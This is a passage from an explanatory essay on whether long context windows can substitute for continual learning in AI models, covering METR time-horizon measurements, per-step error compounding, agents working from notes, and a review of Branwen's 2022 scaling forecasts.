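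As a rough test of the forecast, Nesov said that if the useful length of contexts failed to improve, the first public negative results would probably appear in 2026. Useful length did improve. The best published MRCR score with eight requests and about a million tokens rose from 24.5% in 2025 to 96.3% in 2026. That puts quality ahead of the forecast, but context windows had stopped growing, so their size is behind it. The scores also don't show that a model can use 44 million tokens, and the forecast remains untested at that length. Nesov's schedule runs to 2028 or 2029, when developers could train models for the largest system in the table.

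### Learning without changing the network

A deeper objection is that a model with fixed parameters may be unable to learn a new field properly, however much text fits in its context. A person who studies a subject forms concepts, builds on them and stops needing the original examples, whereas a model has to reconstruct everything from the text each time.

Branwen, although a proponent of scaling, has raised a version of this doubt. When people keep working on a hard task, their success rate tends to level off or keep rising, whereas a model's collapses beyond a certain length. People also repeat a step they once failed until they almost always get it right, even with the equivalent of millions of tokens of other experience between attempts. Branwen questioned whether attention over a context window could explain that.

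One reply is that models need to learn more from each example, whether or not they store the result in their parameters. On this view, fixed parameters are not the real problem. Current training methods need many examples to teach a network anything, so a model that kept training on the job would learn slowly too. The reply weakens the case for updating parameters, but it doesn't help the case for long contexts, because the forecast requires models to learn from explanations in their context. The models that Aycock and colleagues tested with a grammar book in 2024 hardly did this.

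The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel objects to the usual workaround, in which a model condenses a long session into a summary and continues from that. Patel finds that a model often picks up a writer's preferences midway through a session, then loses them when the session ends. Patel argues that a summary can't preserve that kind of understanding, just as written notes can't teach someone the saxophone. In one coding session, the model undid a hard-won optimisation because the summary left out the reason for it.

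Epoch accepts part of this objection but replies that a longer window needs less compression, and that a model could use idle time to reorganise what it has recently seen. A developer could also train a KV cache directly as a dense record of the job, instead of storing the experience as text. Nesov replies that the record doesn't have to be exact. Someone who read a book a year ago keeps the skills but not the words, and a model would only need to do as well as that.

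Other sceptics divide long tasks by how easily a new worker could take them over. Suppose an employer replaces Alice, who has spent months on a project, with Bob, a capable newcomer. If Bob can read her notes, talk to her briefly and carry on smoothly, these sceptics think a model with a modest context window should eventually manage the task. If the project depends on hundreds of connected facts about its own history, Bob will struggle for weeks. They expect models to struggle with such projects indefinitely, because none of that knowledge is on the internet and all of it must fit in the context.

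Some of their opponents reply that tasks that one worker can hand over to another might still be enough to speed up AI research a great deal. But a worker often can't tell which details the next one will need, so deciding what to hand over may require the accumulated understanding that the handover was meant to make unnecessary.

### What success on long tasks measures

Models' performance on long tasks looks like good evidence for the forecast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this performance by a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. In METR's first data, covering 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, and it was about an hour in March 2025.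 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, on mostly software tasks with checkable answers.

If long tasks require a model to use a lot of context, success on them shows the minimum level at which it can do so. But METR measures task length in hours of human work, not tokens. A one-hour task may involve very little text, such as writing a program to decode a few example files, or it may draw on a year's familiarity with the software, as when an engineer fixes a bug.

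Longer horizons can also come entirely from making fewer mistakes. As with the 100-step proof, a model that gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can't recover from an error completes n steps with probability p^n. The length H at which it succeeds with probability s is then

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
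|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 |

Cutting the error rate per step to a tenth lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long. The rise in METR's task lengths from one hour to 27 could therefore mean that the error rate fell from, say, 1% to 0.04%, with no change in how much text a model can use.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive this formula and test how real models depart from it. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge.

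All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of this group, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models lasted considerably more turns, and the gains didn't seem to shrink with size. This supports the scaling hypothesis in an unexpected way, since the larger models had no useful knowledge that the smaller ones lacked and were just more reliable, as nost had predicted.

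Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. When all of these were correct, small models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, but accuracy on that turn rose with model size and was nearly perfect above 200 billion parameters. Models also tend to make more mistakes after seeing their own. When the researchers inserted wrong answers, accuracy dropped, even in larger models.

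Written reasoning removed this effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did just as well on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each turn without using the earlier ones. Deleting the history helped models that didn't reason. Both remedies make a model depend less on its past, which is a problem for a forecast in which models improve by rereading their past work. A record of three years' work would contain many errors, and a model would have to learn from them without imitating them. Epoch reports the same problem in ordinary use, where people abandon a long chat because the model keeps returning to its earlier mistakes.

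Reasoning also let models take many more steps in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. By the formula, that is roughly one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 1,900 for Claude. The task is artificial, though, and Sinha and colleagues say success on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

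### From test tasks to jobs

METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but the individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Human completion times are least certain for the longest tasks. For an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

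Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling time measured mostly on short tasks is a poor guide to how soon models will complete tasks that take humans a month.

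A job inside an organisation depends more on accumulated knowledge than a self-contained test does, so a lack of continual learning should show up there first. Models look weaker in that setting. In Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), six models attempted tasks from the work of Epoch's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found for its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

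Naam's estimates convert scores on a general index of ability into METR horizons, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The rest may have causes other than missing context. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A model could fail at that task through poor judgment, even if it had every relevant document.

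### Working from notes

An agent, a model that acts through software tools, can complete a task that involves much more text than its context window can hold. When the window is nearly full, the agent summarizes its goal, progress and open problems, then starts a new window with the summary at the top. Code, test results and notes stay in files, which it can search and reread. The agent may therefore complete a 27-hour task involving millions of tokens while processing only a fraction of them at a time.

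Qiu (2026), in *Context Scaling*, argues that developers should treat this machinery as something to scale in its own right, because longer windows are only one way of getting the right information to a model. Qiu lists four ways in which it can fail:

- The information was never recorded, or the model has no access to it.
- A summary distorts it.
- The system has it but doesn't select it.
- The model receives it and fails to use it.

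A longer window helps mainly with the second and third. Patel's lost optimisation is an example of the second. Such losses compound, as errors do. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only a 36% chance of surviving 20. Saving the detail in a file avoids this, but the agent still has to look there when it needs the detail.

For work that one person can hand over to another, notes may be enough, and the forecast of very large context windows would then matter little. For work that can't be handed over, the forecast's importance depends on whether a model does better with the complete record than with notes drawn from it. Qiu proposes experiments that would test this directly by holding the model fixed and changing only the context it is given, but reports no such experiments.

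### Branwen's forecasts from 2022

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that continual learning would happen naturally once large models kept training on new data as it came in. This training would change their parameters, so they would not need a giant context window. The table compares this forecast and five others with Branwen's later notes and with the situation in December 2026.

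| Forecast in 2022 | Branwen's later note | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning will come naturally from ongoing training | Research strongly supports it, but it isn't in practical use | Undecided |
| Letting models write out their thoughts will bring further large gains | Still true in 2025 | Right |
| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, will remain the largest transformer that uses all its parameters for every token | None | Right for models of known size |
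| Mixtures of experts may become genuinely useful | They changed greatly, towards many small experts | Right, since most leading open-weight models use them |
| Networks may be able to do without attention | Still plausible, but inferior in practice | Not so far, with one such model among the 101 Raschka counted |
| Automated mathematics may be about to advance abruptly | None | Right, as the disproof of Erdős's conjecture illustrates |

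Branwen raised three of the six forecasts only as possibilities, so they deserve less credit or blame than firm predictions would. The record is still good, and it is best for forecasts that a simple method would keep improving with scale.

Continual learning is the most important exception here. Branwen's note says research supports it, but companies still release models with fixed parameters and supply new information through the context. In Qiu's survey, updated in August 2026, the surrounding software is likewise responsible for keeping a model informed about its current task. Branwen's forecast was about what happens when large models train continuously, so these practices don't refute it. Companies may have avoided continuous training for other reasons, such as the difficulty of testing a model that keeps changing. Branwen also expected most of the developments people had in mind to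 take 10 to 20 years, and few to arrive within two.
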